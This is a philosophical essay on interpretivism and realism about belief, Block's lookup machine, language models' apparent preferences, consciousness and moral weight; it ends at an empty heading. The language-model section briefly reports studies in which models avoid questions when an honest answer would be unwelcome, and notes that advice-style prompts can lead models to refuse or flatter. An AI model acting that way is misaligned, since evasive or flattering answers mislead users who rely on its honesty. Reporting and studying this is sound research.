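A system is *rich* if its perception, memory, actions and surroundings constrain one another so tightly that few interpretations fit them all. This is different from having many parts. Adding a sensor that detects shivering people to a thermostat eliminates many interpretations, but adding a second thermometer of the same kind eliminates none. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, says that animals and people can be seen as very complicated thermostats, and lists the small computer, display and buttons that make a digital thermostat more complex than a chemical bond. But a display doesn't help settle whether the thermostat's states are about heat or water.

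Systems with no goals worth mentioning can be simple or complex. A simple one is the lectern in Dennett's lecture hall. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but we chose that belief and desire to match what we already knew. A hurricane is far more complex and does move, but we cannot predict where it will go by asking what it wants. It draws its energy from warm water, yet when the winds carry it over land and it weakens, it does not turn back towards the sea or try another route.

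beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, gives examples that make the hurricane harder to dismiss. When a layer of fluid is hot enough at the bottom and cool enough at the top, it begins to turn over in regular rolls, which carry heat upwards better than conduction does. He says that the fluid behaves rationally, because it "prefers" the most efficient way of getting rid of the difference in temperature. A hurricane also carries heat upwards from a warm sea, so it presumably has the same "goal". It therefore goes too far to say that a hurricane supports no interpretation in terms of goals. The trouble is that this interpretation is very thin. It assigns the hurricane one goal that never changes, and no beliefs that would help us predict anything.

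His most striking example is a snake-like structure that forms when tiny nickel spheres float on water in an alternating magnetic field. With a plastic bead for a head, the snake swims, picks up loose spheres, grows and gets faster. Physicists who understand it completely still joke about its hunting and bad temper. However, beim Graben describes its swimming as erratic, which suggests that its path does not depend on where the loose spheres are. If so, attributing to the snake a belief about where to find them would not help explain its movement.

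Dennett's story about a phone call shows what the snake lacks. We hear Mrs Gardner say that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. We predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To predict the same thing, a Martian who used only physics would have to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes. If the nearest wine shop were closed, the caller would probably try another, because he remembers what he promised, can see that the door is locked and knows where else to go.

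Beim Graben proposes a stricter test to separate true believers from systems like the snake, requiring that a true believer be able to attribute beliefs and desires to itself and to those who attribute them to it. This excludes the snake, but probably also Dennett's mouse, and it seems too strict for the same reason as Davidson's demand that believers have the concept of belief. Requiring richness excludes the snake but not the mouse. The mouse goes right because it can see both the cat and the cheese, and it would go left if they changed places.

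### Whether only one interpretation is ever left

Some of the remaining choices don't matter. Davidson thought all the remaining choices between good interpretations of a person were like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Anything we can say on one scale we can also say on the other, since F = 1.8C + 32. Utility functions are a clear example, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Tomasik quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who says people can no more improve their bargaining power by changing the scale of their utilities than a physicist can warm a room by switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

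Quine thought the indeterminacy went deeper. In his example, a translator can take "gavagai" to mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". If she chooses the second, she also has to translate words like "same" differently, so that "the same rabbit" becomes "parts of the same rabbit". With enough adjustments of this kind, both translations fit everything the speaker would ever say. Davidson could answer that the adjustments work like the formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Quine could reply that a rabbit and its ear are different things, whereas 32°F and 0°C are the same temperature. They agree that no further fact about the speaker would decide between the translations, but disagree about whether the two conflict.

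More behaviour would not help to choose between these translations, because Quine's rival translation can be adjusted to fit every new sentence the speaker produces. The reversed interpretation of the woman at the window, on which she wants to be cold and always pursues the opposite of what she wants, can be adjusted to fit new behaviour in the same way. More behaviour does rule out the water tank, because a tank differs from a room in ways the device can detect.

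McCarthy doubted that any system of practical interest has radically different but equally good attributions. If such attributions existed, he argued, we would keep running into ambiguities about people we know that we couldn't resolve. This is a good argument against rival attributions that predict different behaviour, but it doesn't rule out rivals that always predict the same behaviour, because we would never notice them.

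He also sensibly suggested that when a system has several good interpretations, we should say it believes something only if *all* the reasonably good ones agree that it does. For the simple thermostat, they agree on almost nothing except that some quantity is too high or too low. For the woman at the window, they agree that she wants the window shut, provided that "reasonably good" excludes the reversed interpretation. Dennett adds that where good interpretations disagree and there is no fact about what someone believes, the absence of a fact is itself objective.

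### A slab in a field and in a dining room

The right surroundings can also make it clearer that something is a table. A stone slab resting on two blocks in a field could be a table, a bench, an altar or the remains of a wall. If we put the same slab in a dining room, with six chairs round it and a lamp above, nobody would hesitate to call it a table. The chairs are the right height for eating at it and the lamp lights its top, so both make the other interpretations less likely.

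But the slab itself contributes very little to this. It is the same in the dining room as it was in the field, and it would be the same in a churchyard. The enriched thermostat would respond to a move, and so would the woman. If somebody carried her desk into the garden, she would stop wanting the window shut and start wanting her coat.

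## Whether inner structure matters as well as behaviour

The interpreters described so far rely mainly on what a system does or would do. Realists about the mind object that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them thinks. If so, an interpretation could fit everything a system would ever do and still be false.

### A machine that looks up its answers

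The best-known example comes from Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The test suggests that to be intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all, is to have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. Block designs a machine that has this capacity for an hour:

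1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

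The list covers every remark the judge could make, so the machine has the counterfactual robustness that Putnam's rock lacked. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and the machine looked it up. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

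He thinks the same method would work for a whole robot. If its eyes sent only pictures made of black and white dots, there would be a finite number of picture sequences in any given period, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each.

Block allows that intelligent things may work very differently from us inside. He imagines that we trade with Martians and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He thinks the lookup machine is not intelligent because its processing is too elementary, though he admits he can't say exactly what more it would need.

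The table would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block gets there by taking an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposing (arbitrarily, he says) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowing about a hundred sentences in an hour. Programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with one reply to each remark, but if the judge types half the sentences, the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even if every atom in the universe stored one reply, there would be too few for the judge's sixth remark.

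In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar system with a human body but no brain. A radio link carries signals from its senses to a computer on Mars, which looks up what a typical human would do and sends instructions back to its muscles. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version in which a computer connected to your body by radio replaces your brain. The computer runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a pattern of signals from the senses, an instruction for the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the body would always respond to the same signals in the same way, so it could never learn.

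An interpreter who watched only the body would attribute ordinary beliefs to it. She would do the same if a living person were steering it by radio, but then the beliefs would be real and she would be wrong only about whose they were. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because somebody at the other end hears the questions. The lookup machine is different because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so nobody hears what the judge says to it.

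### Beliefs as causes

Fodor's reason for thinking that beliefs are inner states is that they cause actions. Applied to the woman at the window, his argument is roughly this:

1. She got up *because* she wanted the window shut and believed that it was open.
2. This "because" is causal. The want and the belief produced her movement.
3. What produces a person's movement is some particular state or event inside her.
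4. So her want and her belief are particular states inside her.

Fodor (*Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, 1980) distinguishes mental states such as beliefs and fears by a representation and the person's relation to it. Believing that the window is open and fearing that it is open involve the same representation but different relations.

This lets realists say what Block's machine lacks. Suppose Aunt Bertha believes that her sister lives in Leeds. One state of her brain presumably helps to produce everything she says about visiting her sister, train fares to the north and the weather in Yorkshire. The machine would make the same remarks from separate entries with no common cause inside it. To make it talk as if the sister had moved to Cardiff, the programmers would have to change an astronomical number of entries.

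Davidson had defended the causal premise in 1963. Suppose the woman also wants to stretch her legs. Either desire would make sense of her getting up, but she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson thought the desire she acted on must be the one that caused her action.

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, replies that an action can depend on a belief without being produced by it. An event *depends* on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. A cause *produces* an event if it is part of the mechanism that generates the event. For example, Curry's niece confesses a wrongdoing to her mother, and she would not have confessed unless she believed that her mother loved her unconditionally. Her confession depends on this belief, whether or not the belief is a working part of some mechanism in her head. Curry finds no evidence in psychological research that people have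 such a mechanism in mind when they attribute beliefs to one another. He points out that Fodor stipulated that they do, and dismissed squabbling about such intuitions as vulgar.

We can often tell which of the woman's two wants moved her by asking whether she would have got up without it. If she would have stayed at her desk had the window been shut, she got up to shut it. But this test fails if either want alone would have made her get up. A realist can say that only one of them actually moved her. An interpretivist has to find a difference in how she acted, such as whether she went straight to the window, or deny that there is a fact about which want moved her.

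Pelczar agrees with Fodor that beliefs cause behaviour, but draws the opposite conclusion about the lookup machine. He argues that beliefs are whatever immediately causes the behaviour that we take as evidence of belief. In a brain, he says, that cause is the way signals to the muscles depend on signals from the senses. He concludes that anything with the same input-output properties, including the body run by spreadsheets, has the same beliefs.

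The argument succeeds only if we count just the most direct cause of an action, but we usually trace actions further back. The last nerve cells to fire before the woman stands up seem to carry out her decision, not to contain her opinion about the window. Pelczar would answer that his opponents must show that belief requires the intermediate processing, and that this processing isn't just how our brains happen to produce the right responses.

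### Whether an attributed state has anything left to cause

If beliefs do cause actions, interpretivists face what philosophers call the exclusion problem, which Jaegwon Kim did most to develop:

1. Nerve signals and muscle contractions are enough to make the woman's arm push the window.
2. Her wanting the window shut is not identical with any of these physical events.
3. Her movement does not have two independent causes that would each have been enough, like a death from two simultaneous bullets.
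4. So her wanting the window shut does not cause her arm to move.

Fodor can respond that this particular want is identical to a particular state of her brain. This is harder for interpretivists to say, because they think having the want consists in fitting an interpretation, and fitting an interpretation doesn't cause anything.

But the same reasoning would imply that almost nothing above the level of basic physics has effects. A thunderstorm could not flood a cellar, for example, because its water molecules would be enough to flood it. The usual reply, which critics of Merricks made about a table and its atoms, is that the storm and its molecules, unlike the two bullets, are not independent causes.

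Another reply is that the higher-level cause is sometimes the better explanation. In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red and is shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its redness explains the peck better, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Similarly, the woman would still have shut the window if slightly different nerve cells had fired, but not if she had wanted it open. Curry describes James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a belief causes an action if changing the belief would have changed or prevented the action.

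These replies work only if a desire is more than a summary of the movement it is supposed to explain. "She shut the window because she tends to shut windows" explains very little, whereas her desire to have it shut also explains why she complained about the draught. Fodor could object that this shows only that her action depends on the desire, not that the desire produces it. But if higher-level causes never produce anything, then thunderstorms don't either, so this is not a special problem for beliefs.

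### Two replies to the lookup machine

At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly *without* a combinatorial explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources a task requires. Each extra remark from the judge multiplies the size of the lookup machine's table by 10¹⁵. No feasible machine could talk like Aunt Bertha by looking up whole conversations, so anything that does talk like her must have some way of working out its replies. In terms of Dennett's theory of patterns, the lookup table is a bit map of a person, and only a far shorter description could fit inside a skull.

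Block answers that Dennett's definition includes a condition on how a system works inside, which concedes Block's main point. He also finds the condition unclear. If intelligent systems have to avoid explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our own methods may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a smaller version of Block's machine might qualify, one that combines a modest table with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

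Block adds the example of a computer that predicts what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could control a robot that behaved exactly like you, perhaps without a combinatorial explosion. He thinks the computer would be calculating paths, not thinking your thoughts, but admits that his argument is incomplete.

Block is right that Dennett's definition is no longer purely about behaviour. But Dennett doesn't need to include a condition on inner structure in the definition. He could treat sensible conversation as very strong evidence that a system has the right inner structure, because a lookup table of the required size cannot physically exist. Block says his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His example therefore works against anyone who thinks the right behaviour would guarantee a mind in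 every possible case. It gives us much less reason to doubt that the people and animals we meet have minds.

Interpretivists can also let the interpreter consider a system's internal states, which Millhouse's test for real patterns and Biehl and Virgo's test for beliefs already start from. Such an interpreter would require an attribution to fit what happens inside the system as well as what it does, including what would happen if somebody altered those states. The belief about Leeds fits Bertha if a single change in her brain would alter all her remarks about where her sister lives, but it does not fit the machine, which has no such state to change. Martians could pass this test without nerve cells like ours.

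This gives realists much of what they wanted, but Fodor would still say that Bertha's inner state is a belief about Leeds even if no interpretation of her as a whole fits.

It is also unclear how much inner structure to require. Pelczar quotes David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who say that the lookup machine's earlier states play the wrong part in causing its later ones. The machine stays as the programmers wrote it, except that its place in the table changes. But that place depends on everything the judge has said, so someone could call it a memory.

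### Language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converse fluently but work very differently from brains. They are not lookup tables. Block estimated that there are a thousand times as many meaningful twenty-word sentences as there are numbers in a model that stores a trillion, so such a model couldn't store a separate reply even to every opening remark. This does not show whether it thinks or only uses a set of very effective tricks.

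In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both the inner states of language models and their dispositions to act. They examine several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, including theories based on the information it carries, its causes and its structure, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. They find the evidence about dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive. They therefore find stronger evidence for the inner representations that Fodor requires than for the dispositions that interpretivists start from.

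In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this approach, which he calls quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief if it meets the interpretivist's conditions for having a belief. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers is only stipulating what "quasi-belief" means, not offering a theory of belief. Interpretivists would say that a quasi-belief is simply a belief, while realists can use the term and leave open whether models have real beliefs. Chalmers is also interested in the internal structure of models. The news site The Decoder reports that he distinguishes finding a concept such as "bridge" in a model from finding an attitude towards the proposition that the bridge is red.

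In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, and presented each pair in both orders. If a model chose at random, its preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. When the largest models answered open questions, they picked the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal states, more accurately for larger models.

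Other research shows how much a model's answers can depend on the wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o seldom gave utilitarian answers, which favour saving the most lives, to moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) points out two problems with their prompt. It asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), which can lead a model to refuse or to flatter the user, and it named the scenarios without describing them. With a prompt that avoided these problems, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99 to 100 per cent of the time, although the replication partly confirmed the earlier finding about a footbridge dilemma. The 2026 paper also cites research in which formatting changes shifted models' answers by up to 76 percentage points.

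Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. Several models strongly favoured options because of their position, and the researchers corrected for this bias. After the correction, more capable models again had more coherent preferences. All the models tended to avoid questions when the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. Wang and colleagues also mention Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

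*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake, and they rated it no better when the outcome was highly ranked.

An interpretivist would treat these results much like Lichtenstein and Slovic's results about bets. She would say that a model prefers one outcome to another if its choices stay the same when the wording and order change. If its choices reverse, she would say only that it gives a particular answer to a particular question. She would also say that a preference with no effect on effort involves less than most human preferences do, since someone who wants a window shut will struggle with a stiff latch.

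Realists would object that a model could choose consistently by imitating how people rank things in its training text. They would be more interested in the finding that researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal states. But a model might contain this information without using it to choose, so realists would ask researchers to alter the relevant states and see whether the model's choices changed as predicted. Interpretivists who also consider inner structure would want the same experiment, and if the choices changed as predicted, both groups would attribute the same preferences to the model. If researchers could find no inner state that controlled the choices, but the choices stayed consistent however the questions were worded, interpretivists who relied only on behaviour would still attribute preferences to the model and realists would not.

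## Feelings, consciousness and moral status

Interpreters could agree on everything the woman at the window believes and wants and still wonder how the draught feels to her. They attribute beliefs and wants mainly to predict what she will do, and their predictions are the same whether the draught feels unpleasant or only makes her behave as if it did. But how it feels matters a great deal to her and to anyone deciding whether to help.

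### Emotions as labels

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack use the term *phenomenal stance* for thinking of something as a subject that has experiences. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik contrasts this with Dennett's physical stance, using the example of a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. From the phenomenal stance, the fish is in agony, while from the physical stance, alarm signals are spreading through its brain, its body is releasing stress hormones, and its synapses are changing in ways that will store a terrible memory. Tomasik thinks these are two descriptions of the same events, and he reports feeling almost as much empathy when he reads the second.

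In his essay on sentience on Reducing Suffering, he describes how to make the phenomenal stance explicit. A *sentience classifier* would take a description of a physical system and return the names of its emotions and a number for how good or bad they are. Given your brain at a joyful moment, it might return "joy" and +100. People already have something like this in their heads, but it is patchy and biased towards creatures like themselves. One could build a better one as follows:

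1. Collect examples that seem clear and score them. Tomasik suggests −50 for a minute of drowning and −400 for a minute of burning alive.
2. Find features that explain the scores, such as signals of bad news reaching many parts of the brain, or efforts to escape.
3. Look for the same features in other systems and score those systems accordingly.

The results depend on how close a match the classifier requires. If it requires the exact computations in your brain, a perfect digital copy of you passes and a dog does not. If it allows roughly similar computations but requires biological senses and limbs, the reverse is true. Tomasik prefers to accept roughly similar computations in any material.

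On this view, asking whether something is *really* conscious is like asking whether the picnickers' rock is *really* a table. Once we know what the thing does, we only have to decide how broadly to apply the word. Part of the answer is a choice, as with Tomasik's example of "justice", but facts can overturn first impressions. For example, a doll that blinks may look more conscious than a fruit fly until we learn that the fly has 100,000 neurons.

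### Illusionism

The comparison with tables explains how we might use the word "conscious", but not why people are so sure that their experiences involve more than brain processes. Frankish (2016) concentrates on that question in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, where he compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. We could respond to an apparent case of psychokinesis by accepting it and revising physics, accepting it and explaining it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or denying it and looking for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists take the second, and Frankish takes the third.

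He denies that experiences have *phenomenal properties*, the felt qualities we seem to find when we attend to our experiences. He thinks they have only *quasi-phenomenal* properties, which are physical properties that introspection misrepresents as felt qualities. He calls the problem of explaining how this happens the illusion problem. It replaces Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why physical processing comes with experience at all.

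Frankish borrows an illustration from Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks like a solid but impossible triangle when viewed from one particular angle. Humphrey suggests that a brain state could likewise look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but magical to the person introspecting on it. Illusionists can't say that this introspection involves felt qualities, because they would then be assuming what they set out to explain away. They therefore have to explain "it seems to me that this hurts" in terms of what the brain represents and what it disposes the person to judge.

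Someone could hold both Tomasik's view and Frankish's, because they are about different things. Tomasik applies "conscious" to physical processes that really occur, so for him some things are conscious in the way that some things are tables. Frankish says that nothing has the extra quality that people attribute to their experiences, which is the counterpart of Alice's "tableness". Tomasik comes close to holding both views in later additions to his essay, where he suggests that our belief in a special inner feel is a bug in the brain's processing.

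### Whether feelings follow from the physics

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that nearly all higher-level facts follow from the physical facts, but that facts about experience do not. For example, someone who knew where every atom in a dining room was could work out that it contained a table. Nobody who accepts that the table exists can conceive of an exact physical copy of the room without one. But Chalmers found no contradiction in the idea of a *zombie*, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience. He concluded that a complete physical description leaves experience out.

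Some physicalists reply that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Tomasik thinks that anyone who really understood the brain would find them inconceivable. In his essay about confusions on Reducing Suffering, he imagines someone in Africa 20,000 years ago whose word "water" means the clear stuff that falls from the sky and trickles through her fingers. For all she knows, it could be made of anything, but once we know the chemistry of H₂O, we can see that it has to be clear and trickle. Tomasik thinks the same is true of the brain. In his view, a system that directs its attention, tells its sensations apart and reports that they feel like something has everything that led us to speak of consciousness. Calling it unconscious would be like denying that a body is walking when its legs are pushing it along.

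Others had similarly compared consciousness to life, heat and cuteness. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, reports Chalmers's answer that consciousness, unlike these, needs an explanation that goes beyond what it does. Tomasik's list of features includes only things that a brain does, so it can't persuade someone who thinks it leaves out the most important feature.

Tomasik has a better argument, which he takes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A zombie Chalmers would write the same books about the mystery of experience for purely physical reasons. Those reasons also exist in the real Chalmers. So we would be convinced that physics leaves something out whether or not it did. This makes our conviction poor evidence that physics leaves something out, though it doesn't show that physics leaves nothing out.

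### When seeming and being coincide

In lectures he gave in 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke pointed out that something can be hot without feeling hot to anyone, and can feel hot without being hot. A stove can be hot in an empty room, and lukewarm water feels hot to frozen hands. Pain is different, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Searle used this to explain why the usual kind of reduction fails for consciousness. When physicists identified heat with the motion of molecules, they set aside how heat feels and kept the physical cause of that feeling. Doing the same with pain would leave out the feeling we wanted to explain.

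This seems to leave nothing to interpret. Both the woman and a colleague could be wrong about what she wants. But if her tooth seems to her to hurt, it hurts, and no better interpretation could show otherwise.

Illusionists answer that "seems" is ambiguous. If "it seems to hurt" just means that she feels pain, then by definition it hurts whenever it seems to. If it means that her brain represents her as having a state with a special inner quality, the representation could be wrong, as other representations can. Frankish cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a scene they thought they could see in detail. This shows that people can be wrong about their own experience. But few people with toothache would be persuaded, because being wrong about how much one sees is very different from being wrong about whether one's tooth hurts in the way it seems to.

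Even if people can't be wrong about their own pain, and so need no interpreter to know they are in it, their certainty doesn't settle which states of a mouse or a fly are of the same kind. Anthis distinguishes between consciousness as something a person refers to in herself and consciousness as a property that any given thing has or lacks. A person may be certain of the first without knowing how to apply the second. A friend of Tomasik's told him that by "pain" he meant *this*, the thing he sometimes had. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik replies that pointing at one electron is enough to define electrons, because they are all alike, but pointing at a wooden table with four legs doesn't settle whether a round metal one, or a rock, is also a table.

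### Pain with nobody watching

Suppose a hare is caught in a snare in an empty wood. If pain is a label, it is hard to see how the hare can be in pain when nobody is there to apply one. Interpretivists said that the castaway has beliefs because someone *could* interpret her, and they can say the same about the hare. But this seems to make the suffering the hare feels now depend on a hypothetical observer.

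In an essay on ethics, Tomasik imagines a universe that contains only one mouse in pain. The mouse can't think "I wish this would stop", but he calls its pain a real event that matters to the mouse. This is consistent with his view because the label "pain" refers to processes in the mouse's brain, which occur whether or not anyone observes them. In his sentience essay on Reducing Suffering, he also warns against thinking of consciousness as an algorithm that enters matter. He prefers to say that consciousness *is* certain physical processes, which an algorithm describes approximately.

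We also apply our standards to places where nobody has them. A mountain could be 3,000 metres high before anyone had defined the metre, and the mouse could meet our standard for pain in a universe without us. But the people who defined the metre could have chosen another length without being wrong. If we could equally well have chosen a standard for pain that excluded the mouse, the account seems to be missing something. Realists say the mouse was either in pain or not, whatever standard anyone chose.

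### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Once we have described the rock on the beach and what the picnickers do with it, any competent speaker can see why it is a borderline table. Jonathan Simon argued in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017) that no description of a creature could show in this way why it is borderline conscious. If we describe the creature in physical terms, it could still be clearly conscious or clearly not, given that zombies are conceivable. If we describe how things feel to it, then it is clearly conscious. Simon concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases. Someone who barely feels an ache is not a borderline case, because they still feel it.

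In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye considered how consciousness could have evolved. Brains evolved gradually, and no single small change seems important enough to have started experience. If experience can't be partly present, either it began suddenly at some arbitrary point or some ingredient of it was there all along. Tye chose the second option and located the ingredient in fundamental particles.

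Schwitzgebel thinks it is better to accept borderline consciousness. He argues that anyone who rejects both panpsychism and a sudden jump from nonconscious to conscious should expect some animals, or some stages in a baby's development, to be in between. We can't imagine such a state from the inside, but he says we shouldn't expect to, because trying to imagine what a state is like already assumes that it is definitely like something.

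Simon's argument also depends on zombies being conceivable, so someone who rejects Chalmers's argument because they deny this has no reason to accept Simon's. And there are plausible borderline cases of consciousness in everyday life. One is the feeling of your feet in your shoes, which you probably weren't attending to until you read this sentence. Tomasik notes on Reducing Suffering that Schwitzgebel left this feeling off his lists of conscious and unconscious examples, but counted as unconscious our responses to pictures that are flashed and masked before we notice them. Tomasik suspects that both involve weak, local signals in the brain, and that there is therefore little reason to classify them differently. Someone who believes in sharp boundaries can reply, as epistemicists do about stones, that there is an exact boundary we can't locate, and this reply is no easier to refute for consciousness.

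*Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014) compares consciousness with life. Viruses have genes and evolve by natural selection, but they have no cells and no metabolism of their own. People disagree about whether viruses are alive, but nobody thinks that some of them contain a hidden life force that would settle the question.

David Papineau, whom Anthis quotes, locates the vagueness in our concepts and not in "how it is for the octopus itself". Anthis goes further and argues that consciousness, as people usually talk about it, does not exist. By his definition, a property exists only if someone with unlimited knowledge and intelligence could say of the vast majority of things whether, and to what extent, they have it. He argues that the usual definition of consciousness, that there is "something it is like" to be the thing, is too vague for this. But being a table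 would meet his standard, because the vast majority of things are clearly not tables. Consciousness would meet it too if things like stones and stars were clearly not conscious. His argument therefore requires that the usual definition leave even stones undecided, which is a much bolder claim than that it leaves octopuses undecided.

### Interpreted attitudes and real feelings

These objections are all much stronger for feelings than for beliefs. Few people would object to saying that a man half believes it will rain if he packs an umbrella but leaves his washing outside. This suggests a middle position, on which interpretation determines what a system believes and wants, but whether it feels anything is a further fact. Kim ended up close to this position in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), where he argued that we can explain beliefs and desires by what they do, but not the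 felt qualities of experience.

Tomasik once held a similar view. He recalls on Reducing Suffering that he first thought of a creature's welfare as a real quantity that we could only guess at. Later he thought that the creature's experiences were real but that the person judging them chose the number assigned to them. When a friend asked in 2007 how he arrived at such numbers, he answered, "Ultimately I make stuff up that seems plausible to me." Two years later he decided that consciousness was also something an observer attributes to a creature.

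The middle position would help against Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, on which the woman wants to be cold. If the cold really feels unpleasant to her, that fact counts against the interpretation. Tomasik describes an artificial mind in which this kind of reversal really occurs. A fault flips the sign of the message from its emotional centre to the part that controls action, so the creature seeks out what it finds awful. He would give most weight to the emotional centre, but someone still has to decide which part is the emotional centre and which of its signals mean "awful". The middle position implies that these questions have right answers but provides no way to find them.

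Feelings are also harder to separate from attitudes than the position suggests. People with pain asymbolia say they feel pain but don't mind it. Tomasik thinks this kind of pain is not very bad, and concludes that wanting pain to stop is a large part of what makes it bad. If he is right, and if wanting is a matter of interpretation, then how bad a pain is depends partly on interpretation, even if the feeling itself is a further fact.

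### Moral weight by degree

If consciousness comes in degrees, moral weight may too. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5°C "prefers" that temperature, and whether we wrong it by opening a window. He gives its preference an extremely small weight, and thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. This comparison sets only an upper limit on the weight. If the weight is above zero, thwarting enough thermostats would be worse than leaving the mouse to shiver.

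Small changes in how we measure the degree can make a large difference. Tomasik suggests comparing numbers of neurons, or their square roots, as a rough guide. A person has about 86 billion neurons, so a person counts for about 860,000 fruit flies by the first method and about 930 by the second. No fact about people or flies determines which method to use.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) records a disagreement about whether a thing's degree of consciousness ever reaches zero. Tomasik thinks of a concept as having a centre, and measures how well an object fits the concept by the inverse of its distance from that centre. He takes every distance to be finite, so every object fits to some degree. A person might fit "conscious" at 99 per cent and an electron at something like 0.01 per cent, much as a turtle might fit "mammal" at 0.1 per cent.

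Luke Muehlhauser, the researcher who interviewed him, agreed that consciousness has no sharp boundary but thought it strange to apply a concept, even weakly, to everything that slightly resembles its usual examples. He argued that nobody would tell an admirer of contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that she should be slightly fond of sea slugs because they are slightly similar to those buildings. He called the general principle "pan-everythingism about everything".

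Muehlhauser's argument is stronger. Tomasik's conclusion depends on his formula, not on the fact that all distances are finite. If *d* is the distance from the centre, 1/*d* never reaches zero. But we could measure fit as 1 − *d*/*r* up to some distance *r*, and as zero beyond that. Fit would still fade gradually near the boundary, and electrons would score zero. Tomasik accepts that cutting off his scale at a very low value might bring his practical conclusions close to Muehlhauser's.

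### Very many very simple systems

The cut-off matters because simple systems are numerous. The universe contains about 10⁸⁰ electrons. If we give each of eight billion people a weight of 1, the electrons together outweigh them unless each has a weight below about 10⁻⁷⁰. Open Philanthropy reports that Tomasik has no estimate of the true weight but thinks the total might matter. He argues that tiny degrees of fit become important to anyone trying to maximise something. A machine built to make as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a minute fraction of a table, because if it did, enough electrons would count for more than a table. His weights for different interpretations of the same system raise a similar worry because they favour simple computations.

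In *Flavors of Computation*, Tomasik discusses the objection that a car can drive, but its steering wheel does not drive a little. Some properties belong only to a whole whose parts work together, and consciousness may be one of them. Tomasik calls this a valid point that may be a reason to attribute less consciousness to simple physics, but adds that how much we attribute is up to us. He proposes to call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. Similarly, if driving mattered morally, we would decide how much a steering wheel mattered and set its degree of "drive-ness" to match.

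People usually care about a creature *because* it is conscious. Under this proposal, we call it conscious to the degree that we care about it, so its consciousness can't be our reason for caring. The proposal also undermines the argument about electrons, because someone who feels no concern for them can set their degree of consciousness at zero. Tomasik dislikes the thought that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else, and would to some extent prefer to limit his concern to complex animals. In practice, he compromises by dividing votes among several moral theories, as in a parliament.

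### Firms and states

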